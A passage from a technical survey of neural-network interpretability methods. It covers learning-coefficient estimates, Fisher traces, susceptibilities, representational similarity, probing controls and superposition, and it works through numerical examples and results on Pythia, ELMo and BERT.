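If τμ is much larger than γ, this is close to 1/2 whatever the curvature, so the method counts constrained directions. If γ is much larger than τμ, the method gives almost zero.

For (u + v)², the curvature is 4 along the line v = u and 0 along the line v = −u. With τ = 100 and γ = 100, the estimate is 0.40 instead of 0.50. Raising τ to 10,000 gives 0.499. If we keep τ at 100 and raise γ to a million to hold the draws close, the estimate falls to 0.0002, because the draws then depend almost entirely on the distance penalty rather than the loss.

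The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on a random batch of data and adds random noise to every weight. Ji and colleagues checked how far it moves the weights of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. With the settings of the reference software, weights had typically moved about three times the size of a typical weight by the end of the chains of draws. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The downhill steps also fitted the model to the small batch, so the average loss fell below its starting value. As a result, nearly all the estimates of the learning coefficient were negative, which is impossible for the true value. The median estimate was −172 at the smaller step size and the lower of two values of τ.

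In another sweep, with a far weaker pull towards the trained weights, the loss of the full model rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models had lost nearly everything they had learned. Preventing this would require a pull of γ ≈ 700,000, which is so strong that the loss would have almost no influence on the samples.

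Ji and colleagues therefore defined the permitted region explicitly, for instance by limiting how much the predictions and accuracy could change. The loss was almost exactly quadratic inside this region, and the estimate at practical values of τ followed a simpler quantity, the Fisher trace. The Fisher matrix gives the curvature of the change in predictions in every direction of weight space, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures. The estimate and the Fisher trace ranked the final model's components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997.

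A sum of curvatures and a count of constrained directions can behave very differently. With curvatures of 100, 1 and 0, the sum is 101 and the count is 2, so λ = 1. If the largest curvature doubles, the sum nearly doubles but λ stays at 1. To approach the count, Ji and colleagues calculated the estimate from the full set of curvatures at much larger τ. The estimate kept growing as τ rose, because there was no sharp cutoff between constrained and free directions to define a true number, as with the logit tables in the previous section.

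### A test against a known circuit

Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ji and colleagues used them to test whether geometric scores agree with the causal roles of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks). The model's task was to predict closing brackets in strings with four bracket types.

The model's accuracy on this task shows how much a score can depend on what counts as a mistake. At the end of training, it predicted the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the positions. But 77 per cent of its errors were opening brackets, which are legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

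Ji and colleagues first found a circuit of 26 components using interventions, without any geometric measurement. They also identified a small set of activation directions that tracks the open brackets. Removing those directions from the components that write them lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random sets of directions of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6. This seems to be strong evidence for the circuit, but it doesn't rule out another circuit that passes the same tests.

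A component's causal effect was the change in the model's predictions when the researchers ablated it. On the final model, the estimated learning coefficient ranked components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, which had only 177 scored positions compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings. The correlations also depended on how the researchers measured distance between weights, so the score describes a component only relative to that choice. In the main analysis, they scaled each change by the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they used the same absolute scale for every weight, which also changed the size of the perturbations, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text.

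To compare Fisher trace with causal effect over training, Ji and colleagues measured how both changed from one checkpoint to the next. For each of the 144 components, they ranked these changes, removed what the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step could predict, and correlated the remainders. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components.

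However, nearly all of the association between components' Fisher traces and their causal effects came from a trend shared across the whole model. Each component's Fisher trace had an association of 0.50 with the median causal effect of all components, almost the same as with the component's own effect. The association with the effect of a randomly chosen other component was 0.26. The Fisher trace may therefore help show when causal effects are changing across the model, but it does little to identify which component is responsible.

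A component's trace also depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. They attributed 44 per cent of the change in a component's trace to weights downstream of it, 35 per cent to weights upstream and 21 per cent to its own weights. Late in training, changes in a component's own weights would have lowered its trace if nothing else had changed, but changes in its input raised it.

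Two other scores were more specific. The gain Fisher measures how the predictions respond to a slight scaling of a component's output, and its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. That correlation is a little less impressive because ablation also scales the output, all the way to zero. The estimate at large τ, which approximates a count of constrained directions, correlated at 0.47 with changes in causal effect for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged.

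Scores for single components can also mislead when components can replace one another. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab with a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves the output at 1, so each looks useless on its own, but setting both to zero brings the output to 0. The eight heads in Pythia's first layer behave somewhat like this. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

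### Responses to a shift in the data

A score that measures how a component responds to particular data can show more about its role than a single overall number. Suppose that a small share h of the training data comes from a different source, such as legal text. Let φ be the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary, averaged over nearby weights as before. The component's susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as h increases from zero, divided by τ. It is a first-order response, which means that it describes very small shifts only. Researchers don't need to retrain the model to find it, because

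χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L is the loss on the original data, L′ is the loss on the new source, and the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. The new source can be as narrow as a single token in a single context.

In an example with one weight change u, an average loss of ½u² and τ = 1, the draws of u have a variance of 1. A token whose loss is 3 times as steep, 1.5u², has χ = −1. The value is negative because giving that token more weight makes the average loss steeper, which keeps the draws closer to its minimum. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret negative values as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and positive values as a sign that it suppresses the token. But in this example, a token whose loss does not depend on u has χ = +½, so a positive value may just mean that the token relies on the component less than the average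 token does.

Baker and colleagues measured these responses in a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. They put the responses in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head, and computed its principal components, the patterns that account for the most variation. The first component was nearly uniform across the heads and explained 95 per cent of the variance in one layer and 99 per cent in the other. It seemed to reflect where words begin and end.

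The second pattern separated word endings from induction patterns, in which an unusual pair of tokens recurs later in the text. It also separated the heads, with positive values for exactly the five that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit. In this circuit, heads in the first layer keep track of earlier tokens, and heads in the second layer use this information to predict that a sequence will repeat. If the signs were random and independent, an exact match in both layers would happen about once in 16,000 tries. The separation appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined.

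This pattern explained only 1.83 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second. The researchers could recognise it because they already knew which heads formed the circuit. Principal component analysis always returns patterns, and someone without that knowledge would have had little reason to identify this one as a circuit.

Wang and Murfet also ran an experiment, retraining the same kind of model with different weights on the tokens that the second pattern had singled out. Giving the strongest of these tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Quadrupling their weight made the heads form earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. A model is unlikely to learn induction without examples of it, so the experiment mainly confirms that the pattern had identified the right tokens.

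*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) searched 780,000 tokens in context for groups with similar responses in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters. The asterisk appears in separate clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks text for emphasis. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. The model's responses therefore depend on a token's role as well as its identity.

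Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M, so some mismatches may reflect differences between the models. Both models learned from the same text, and this common source of structure makes agreement between the methods weaker evidence.

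The clusters remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens' responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But searching for clusters directly in the larger models produced only 241 to 358. A larger model presumably makes at least as many distinctions, so the decline probably comes from the measurement. Gordon and colleagues mention harder sampling and noisier distances as possible causes. Their samples came from a modified version of SGLD, and the failures that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B are a good reason to check whether these samples strayed too.

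Clusters are evidence about features, meaning distinctions the network is sensitive to, but they do not show how the network computes those distinctions. For example, a cluster of closing quotation marks does not show how the model detects that a quotation is open.

### What similarity scores ignore

Another common score compares the activations of two networks, or of one network at two times. Since the networks may have different units, researchers usually compare relations between inputs. A representational similarity matrix, or kernel, has an entry for every pair of inputs x and x′:

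Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′),

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and N is the number of units. For the inputs 2 and 3, the hidden units of f give (2, 1) and (3, 2), so the entry is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. In g all these activations are zero, and so is the entry. The kernel can therefore distinguish two networks that no test of their outputs could separate.

Applying the same rotation to all the activations leaves every entry of the similarity matrix Φ unchanged, so Φ can't be used to detect the rotation. This is sensible for the residual stream, but it is a drawback if the goal is to learn what individual units do. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) cites a model of the brain by Qin and colleagues in which single neurons' responses to an animal's position change greatly over time, while the similarities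 between positions stay nearly constant.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) reduces the comparison to one number. It subtracts the average activation, computes the two kernels K₁ and K₂, and divides their overlap by their sizes:

CKA = Σ K₁K₂ / √(ΣK₁² · ΣK₂²),

with the sums over all pairs of inputs. A value of 1 means that the kernels are proportional. The formula gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and these need not be the ones that matter for the output.

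Suppose that inputs have two independent properties, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 and equally common in all four combinations. Three networks represent them as follows:

- Network A has activations (3a, b).
- Network B has activations (3a, 0).
- Network C has activations (a, 3b).

The CKA between A and B is 9/√82, or about 0.99, even though B has lost b completely. Between A and C it is 18/82, or about 0.22, even though both contain a and b and a later layer could read either property from either network. As a measure of the information available to later layers, CKA therefore ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. The example is contrived, but the same thing can happen wherever an important feature has a small variance.

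Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also note that kernels are more sensitive to small coordinated changes across many units than to a large change in one. A single unit that determines the model's output on rare inputs could probably change a lot with little effect on a similarity score.

### When a few statistics are enough

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues make a strong case for summaries. They define a summary statistic of learning as a quantity that has far fewer dimensions than the network has units and is enough to predict the network's performance throughout training. They can often show that very little information is needed to predict this performance.

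Their simplest case is a perceptron, a network with one output, D inputs and a weight vector w. It learns from examples that a "teacher" of the same form has labelled using weights w*. If the inputs are random and independent, two numbers determine its performance on new data:

Q = w·w / D and R = w·w* / D.

When the output is only a sign and the teacher's weights are scaled so that w*·w* / D is 1, the error rate is arccos(R/√Q)/π, because the two networks disagree on inputs that fall in the angle between their decision boundaries. For Q = 1 and R = 0.9, the error rate is 14.4 per cent. As D becomes large, Q and R also follow a fixed pair of equations during training, provided that every step uses a new example and the step size is scaled suitably. We can therefore predict the whole learning curve without tracking the individual weights.

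Many different weight vectors have the same Q and R. With 10,000 input dimensions, the weight vectors that have Q = 1 and R = 0.9 form a sphere of 9,998 dimensions. They all make errors equally often, but on different inputs. So Q and R determine the error rate but not the function or the weights.

For a network with one hidden layer of N units and a teacher with K units, the same approach needs N + N² + NK numbers. With N = 5, K = 3 and D = 10,000, that is 45 numbers instead of 50,005 weights. The approach is hard to apply to a language model or a brain, because R compares the network with its teacher and neither has a known teacher. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that finding the relevant overlaps without one needs more theory.

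In very wide networks with many layers, kernels take over the role of Q and R. Starting from random weights, and with training on the full dataset in small steps, the output for an input x changes as

df(x)/dt = −average over x′ of [ Σ_ℓ G_ℓ₊₁(x, x′) Φ_ℓ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′) ].

Φ_ℓ is the similarity matrix of layer ℓ. G is a corresponding matrix for gradients, which measures whether the outputs for x and x′ depend on the hidden units in similar ways. The last factor is the slope of the loss L with respect to the output for x′. An error on x′ changes the answer for x only if the two inputs are similar in both ways in at least one layer.

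As Zavatone-Veth and colleagues stress, the activation kernels alone are therefore not enough, in general, to predict learning. In this theory, predicting learning also requires the gradient kernels and the output errors. How to estimate gradient kernels reliably from recordings remains an open problem. Comparing two networks only by CKA leaves out the gradient kernels and output errors, and it reduces the activation kernels to one number.

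When the theory has all the inputs it needs, its predictions can be very accurate. For networks with three hidden layers of 2,500 units, trained on ten examples, it closely matched the measured kernels and how the loss changed during training. In a related experiment with 2,000 units per layer, one network's initial weights came from a bell-shaped distribution and another's took only two values. After training, the weight distributions still differed visibly, but the kernels showed no substantial differences. This is good evidence that the statistics are enough to predict performance, and it also shows that they do not determine the weights.

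The disagreement between this work and the criticism of similarity scores is therefore smaller than it looks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues want to predict the performance of networks whose architecture and learning rule they know and whose units are statistically interchangeable. That interchangeability also makes the statistics fairly robust to recording only some of the units. The critic wants to know which features a network represents or what algorithm it uses, and statistics averaged over all the units can be insufficient to determine either. Results for wide networks that start from random weights also may not apply to a trained language model with specialised heads.

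A modest summary does answer one question about a fixed representation, namely how well a separately trained linear readout can predict a continuous quantity from the activations. According to Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, the relevant statistics are the mean and covariance of the activations, together with how the quantity lines up with the main directions of variation. In the example with a and b, network A has variances of 9 and 1 in its two directions, and b lies along the second. Network B has variances of 9 and 0, so a linear readout can recover b from A but not from B. The CKA of 0.99 does not reveal this difference.

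## What does a successful probe show?

The linear readout that can recover b from network A but not from network B is a probe. A probe has its own weights, so its score depends on both the layer and what the probe learned in training. Much of the research on probes is about how to separate these two contributions.

### Training and scoring a probe

Consider a network whose inputs a and b are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. It has two hidden ReLU units,

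h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, −a − b),

and its output is h₁ − h₂, which equals a + b. To test whether the hidden layer represents the property "a equals b", we run the network on labelled inputs and save the activations. They are (2, 0) if both inputs are +1, (0, 2) if both are −1, and (0, 0) if the inputs differ. The network's weights stay fixed from then on. The probe gives the property a probability

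p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + c))),

and training adjusts w₁, w₂ and c to lower the loss.

When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, p is ½ for every input and the average loss is 1 bit. The first training step changes w₁ in proportion to the average of (label − p)·h₁, where the label is 1 if a equals b and 0 otherwise. This average is 0.25. The step changes w₂ by the same amount and leaves c at zero. Further steps lead to values such as w₁ = w₂ = 5 and c = −5. With these values, the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.993 on every input, and the average loss is about 0.01 bits. In a real study, researchers score the probe on inputs it was not trained on and compare the result with always guessing the most common label.

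The method became popular after Alain and Bengio attached a linear probe to every layer of several image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In the 50-layer ResNet-50, the probes' error at predicting the image's class fell almost steadily with depth. Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the period when such studies flourished and catalogued many properties that probes can find in activations.

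### Present, easy to read, or used

A high score might mean that the layer contains information about the property, that this information is easy to read out, or that the network uses it. The score establishes that the information is present. Subtracting the probe's average loss on new inputs from the uncertainty about the label gives a lower bound on the mutual information between label and activation. In the example, the bound is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 bits out of a possible 1.

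Finding information about a property in a layer shows little, because the input contains that information too. By the data processing inequality, a layer computed from the input can't contain more information about a property than the input does. Alain and Bengio noticed that this seems to conflict with their results, in which probes on deeper layers scored better. Their explanation was that a network makes information easier to use. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion much faster from the photograph.

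The small network behaves the same way. A linear probe on a and b can do no better than predict p = ½ for every input, even though a and b completely determine the property. The hidden layer adds no information, but it puts the property in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

The probe's score of 0.993 does not show whether the network uses the property. The probe reads the sum h₁ + h₂, while the output depends on the difference h₁ − h₂. If we remove the direction (1, 1) from the activations, the probe no longer works, but every output stays the same. For example, (2, 0) becomes (1, −1), and the output is still 2. If we remove the direction (1, −1) instead, the output is 0 for every input, but a probe can still read the property perfectly.

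### Information that a given reader can use

Xu and colleagues proposed a definition in 2020 that makes "easy to read" precise. They first choose a class V of allowed readers, for instance all logistic regressions. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any reader in V can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. For logistic regressions in the example, the inputs a and b provide 1 − 1 = 0 bits about whether they are equal, and the hidden layer provides nearly 1 bit. Usable information can therefore grow from layer to layer. If V contains every possible function, the definition gives ordinary mutual information, which is 1 bit in both places.

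In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weaker probe only gives a looser lower bound. But any layer from which one could reconstruct the sentence contains as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so an ideal probe would give the same result for all such layers.

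The objection is correct about mutual information, which is why mutual information is a poor way to compare layers. Usable information allows a comparison, but every result then depends on the class of probes considered. The claim "the layer encodes tense" is therefore incomplete unless it states which kind of probe can recover tense from the layer.

### How much did the probe learn by itself?

A flexible probe with plenty of training data may learn a task almost from scratch. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) estimates how far this happens by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. Its probes use the first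 layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly arbitrary labels. Its mistakes also suggest that it was building its own categories. It often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, perhaps by combining separate signs of a plural and of a name. The linear probe made this error much less often.

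Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe guess its part of speech. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better.

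Control tasks have problems too. Pimentel and colleagues point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which may make it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading control result for a method that prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the methods compared, but other tests indicated that it was the best. Each random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain the word's identity, so the control's assumption that activations contain nothing about the tags is usually false.

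The right control depends on which shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes at the layers examined beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore used information beyond position, although they could still rely on an unidentified shortcut.

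Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. In their online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this for each later block, retraining the probe on all the labels sent so far.

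If a probe guesses on the first ten of 100 yes-or-no labels and then gives each right answer a probability of 0.99, the total code length is 10 bits plus 90 × 0.0145, or about 11.3 bits. If it guesses on the first 50 before reaching the same level, the total is about 50.7 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the relation between activations and labels was much harder to learn in the second.

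A probe with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo's word embeddings, which represent each word without its context, predicted random tags more accurately (96.3 per cent) than real ones (93.7 per cent). But the real tags had the shorter description length, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random tags. In the first layer above the embeddings, the gap widened to 96 against 515. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the embeddings with ten probe designs. Accuracy wrongly favoured the random tags in eight of them, and description length never did. A second way of calculating description length, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

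So description length is a better measure than accuracy of how easily a probe can learn a property from a layer. But it still depends on the chosen family of probes and, like accuracy, doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

### What probes find in untrained networks

Another baseline is a network with random weights, which cannot have learned the property. Alain and Bengio trained probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Probe error fell from 8 per cent on the raw images to 2 per cent after the random layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. The random layers produce many new nonlinear combinations of pixels, some of which are useful to a linear probe.

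Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. They reported accuracies and online description lengths for the first layer above the embeddings.

| Task | Embeddings only | Random layers | Trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462 kilobits) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
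| Role in the sentence | 81.1% (381) | 84.4% (365) | 91.9% (212) |

For parts of speech, mixing in the neighbouring words with a random network raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and training added only another 2.1. Training made a much larger difference to the phrase task. Description length usually separated the trained network from the random one more clearly than accuracy did. One exception was the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the code that counts the probe's weights was slightly shorter for the random network's second layer (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained network's (56.8 kilobits).

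In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They train the same probe on many randomised copies of a network and count how often a copy does at least as well as the trained network. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 0.01. They first tested probes that predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from the layers of BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Probes on the randomised copies can presumably predict sentiment because averaging the vectors for a review's words, even random vectors, preserves some information about which words it contains.

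When probed for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers outperformed the randomised copies. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because the test measures what training has added, and much of the information is already available from the words and survives random processing.

Their third experiment revisits a well-known claim that language models contain a linear map of the world. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, this fell to about 38%. With trained layers, the score rose slightly above that of the embeddings and ended about 25 standard deviations above the scores from the random layers. That is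 very strong evidence that training added something, but most of the score came from the embeddings, so someone who saw only the final score could easily give the later layers too much credit for the map.

### Variables that a network carries but does not use

Even a property that training has made easy to read may have no effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes found properties that the model did not need for its task. They also cite two 2026 studies of models that reason in activations instead of words, in which the supposed intermediate thoughts often did not cause the answers.

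Brackets again allow a more controlled test, because the relevant variables have exact values. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested strings with 20 to 40 bracket types. To choose a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. It could also track the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between brackets in the tree that describes their nesting.

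In four harder versions of the task, a linear probe for depth explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variance. Removing the directions the probe found did not lower accuracy. By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues stopped the second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014.

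The result for distance is less convincing because the probe barely predicted distance. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true values, and its fraction of variance explained was negative. Removing the eight dimensions most closely aligned with this probe lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random dimensions out of 64 lowered it by 48.5. The probe seems to align with a part of the activation space that affects the output unusually little.

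Whether the models appear to use these variables also depends on where one intervenes. Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on the output of the final block and describe removing the directions in the same layer. Attention has already retrieved the opening bracket by then, so this removal cannot affect the retrieval. They also removed the corresponding directions from the query and key vectors, which a head compares to determine where to attend. Removing eight dimensions this way reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.778, from nearly 1.

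Sharma and colleagues therefore think that the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry that the probes detected. But they describe no comparison with random directions for this second test, and removing random directions was very damaging in the first. The experiments show that the last step, from the final activation to the output, doesn't need the linear record of depth, but they don't show whether an earlier step does.

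### When a linear probe fails

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. A linear probe on the inputs a and b can't recover the property, although the next layer needs only two ReLU units to make it readable. In ResNet-50, probe error fell from 0.77 after the eighth block to 0.31 after the sixteenth. The later blocks compute their activations from the earlier ones, so the information behind the lower error must already have been present after the eighth block. Part of the high early error came from the measurement, because Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image to keep the probes small. At the input, this left only three numbers per image, the averages of red, green and blue, and the probe's error was 0.99.

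Syntax gives a similar example. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence governs another, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) was right 89.0 per cent of the time and one with two hidden layers was right 93.9 per cent of the time. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about syntax. But when they chose the probes' settings to improve selectivity, the gap shrank from 4.9 points to 1.8, so part of the original difference may have come from the larger probe's capacity.

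The information may also be at a different position in the text. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket and then restored single activations from the original run. At the closing bracket, restoring the activation just before the second attention layer had essentially no effect, while restoring it just after that layer always recovered the right answer. Information about the bracket's type had reached that position only through attention. A probe at the closing bracket would probably have missed it just before that layer, when it was still at another position.

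Some properties are also much more prominent in activations than others that the network computes equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this in 2024 by training networks to output several properties of the same input. Properties that were simple to compute or learned first tended to have stronger representations than complex or later ones, even when the outputs were equally accurate. Similarity measures such as CKA will therefore tend to reflect the simple properties. Probes with a penalty on large weights are similarly biased, because reading a weak signal requires large weights.

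More flexible probes can find nonlinear encodings, but they bring back the risk of crediting the network with work the probe did. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues in which methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm could produce explanations even for random networks. Without some limit on the probe's flexibility, success is nearly guaranteed and so shows very little.

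### Removing what the probe found

Intervening on the same directions can provide evidence that the model uses them, which the probe's score does not. In Pythia-1B's bracket circuit, for instance, Ji and colleagues removed the directions that track open brackets from the components that write them, and this did far more damage than removing random directions. The comparison matters because any removal can push activations outside their usual range and do general damage. Together, the probe and the intervention support the claim that these components affect this output through these directions, at least on inputs of this kind.

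If removing the directions has no effect, the test shows only that the output doesn't depend on those directions. In the small network, removing the direction (1, 1) leaves the activations (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). A linear probe can no longer detect whether a equals b, but a nonlinear probe can, and the output is still zero exactly when the inputs differ.

The same thing seems to have happened in the bracket transformers. A linear probe on the final activations identified the type of the most recent open bracket with 100 per cent accuracy, but removing the direction it found did far less damage than blocking attention. The output layer reads those same activations and nearly always produces the right closing bracket, so it must use the type in some form, and the removal evidently left enough of that information behind. Training a new probe after the removal would help detect such leftover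 information, especially if the new probe can also read nonlinear encodings.

A more demanding test is to change the property's value along the direction and check whether the output changes to match. If changing an activation from "round bracket open" to "square bracket open" makes the model write a square closing bracket, general damage to the activation is unlikely to explain the result. This test can still mislead. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that replacing part of an activation can trigger an alternative pathway and so give a false impression of how the network works.

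## Can the features packed into an activation vector be read back?

A probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. It is more ambitious to list every feature in an activation and measure how strong each one is. The activation may hold more features than it has dimensions, which again leaves more unknowns than readings, so sparsity determines whether recovery is possible. A new difficulty is that the features' directions come from training, and researchers usually don't know them.

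### Five features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional layer might store five features as directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

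The overlap is cos 72°, or 0.31, between neighbouring directions and cos 144°, or −0.81, between directions that are not neighbours. In the readings below, every present feature has strength 1.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

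The errors in these readings are called interference. In the first two rows, subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU leaves only the features that are present. In the third row, the largest reading belongs to feature 2, which is absent. No decoder can correct this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the activation is the same as if feature 2 were present alone at strength 0.62. A sparsity assumption would favour this wrong answer, since it needs only one feature.

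Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Earlier researchers had speculated about it, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn it. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Interference adds less error when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks.

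How much one can read back also depends on the decoder. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of two features in one dimension. Suppose the layer stores features x₁ and x₂ as the single number h = x₁ − x₂, and each feature independently equals 1 in 10 per cent of inputs and 0 in the rest. The best linear estimate of x₁ from h explains half of the variance of x₁. The ReLU estimate, max(0, h), explains 89 per cent, because it is wrong only when both features are present. If each feature is present in only 1 per cent of inputs, the ReLU estimate explains 99 per cent of the variance, while the linear estimate still explains half.

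### How wide must the layer be?

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and m features, of which at most k are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. We want to read every feature to within an error ε, using one fixed linear readout per feature that works for every combination of k features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that d of order k² log m is enough and that d of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary. Nonlinear methods from compressed sensing need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

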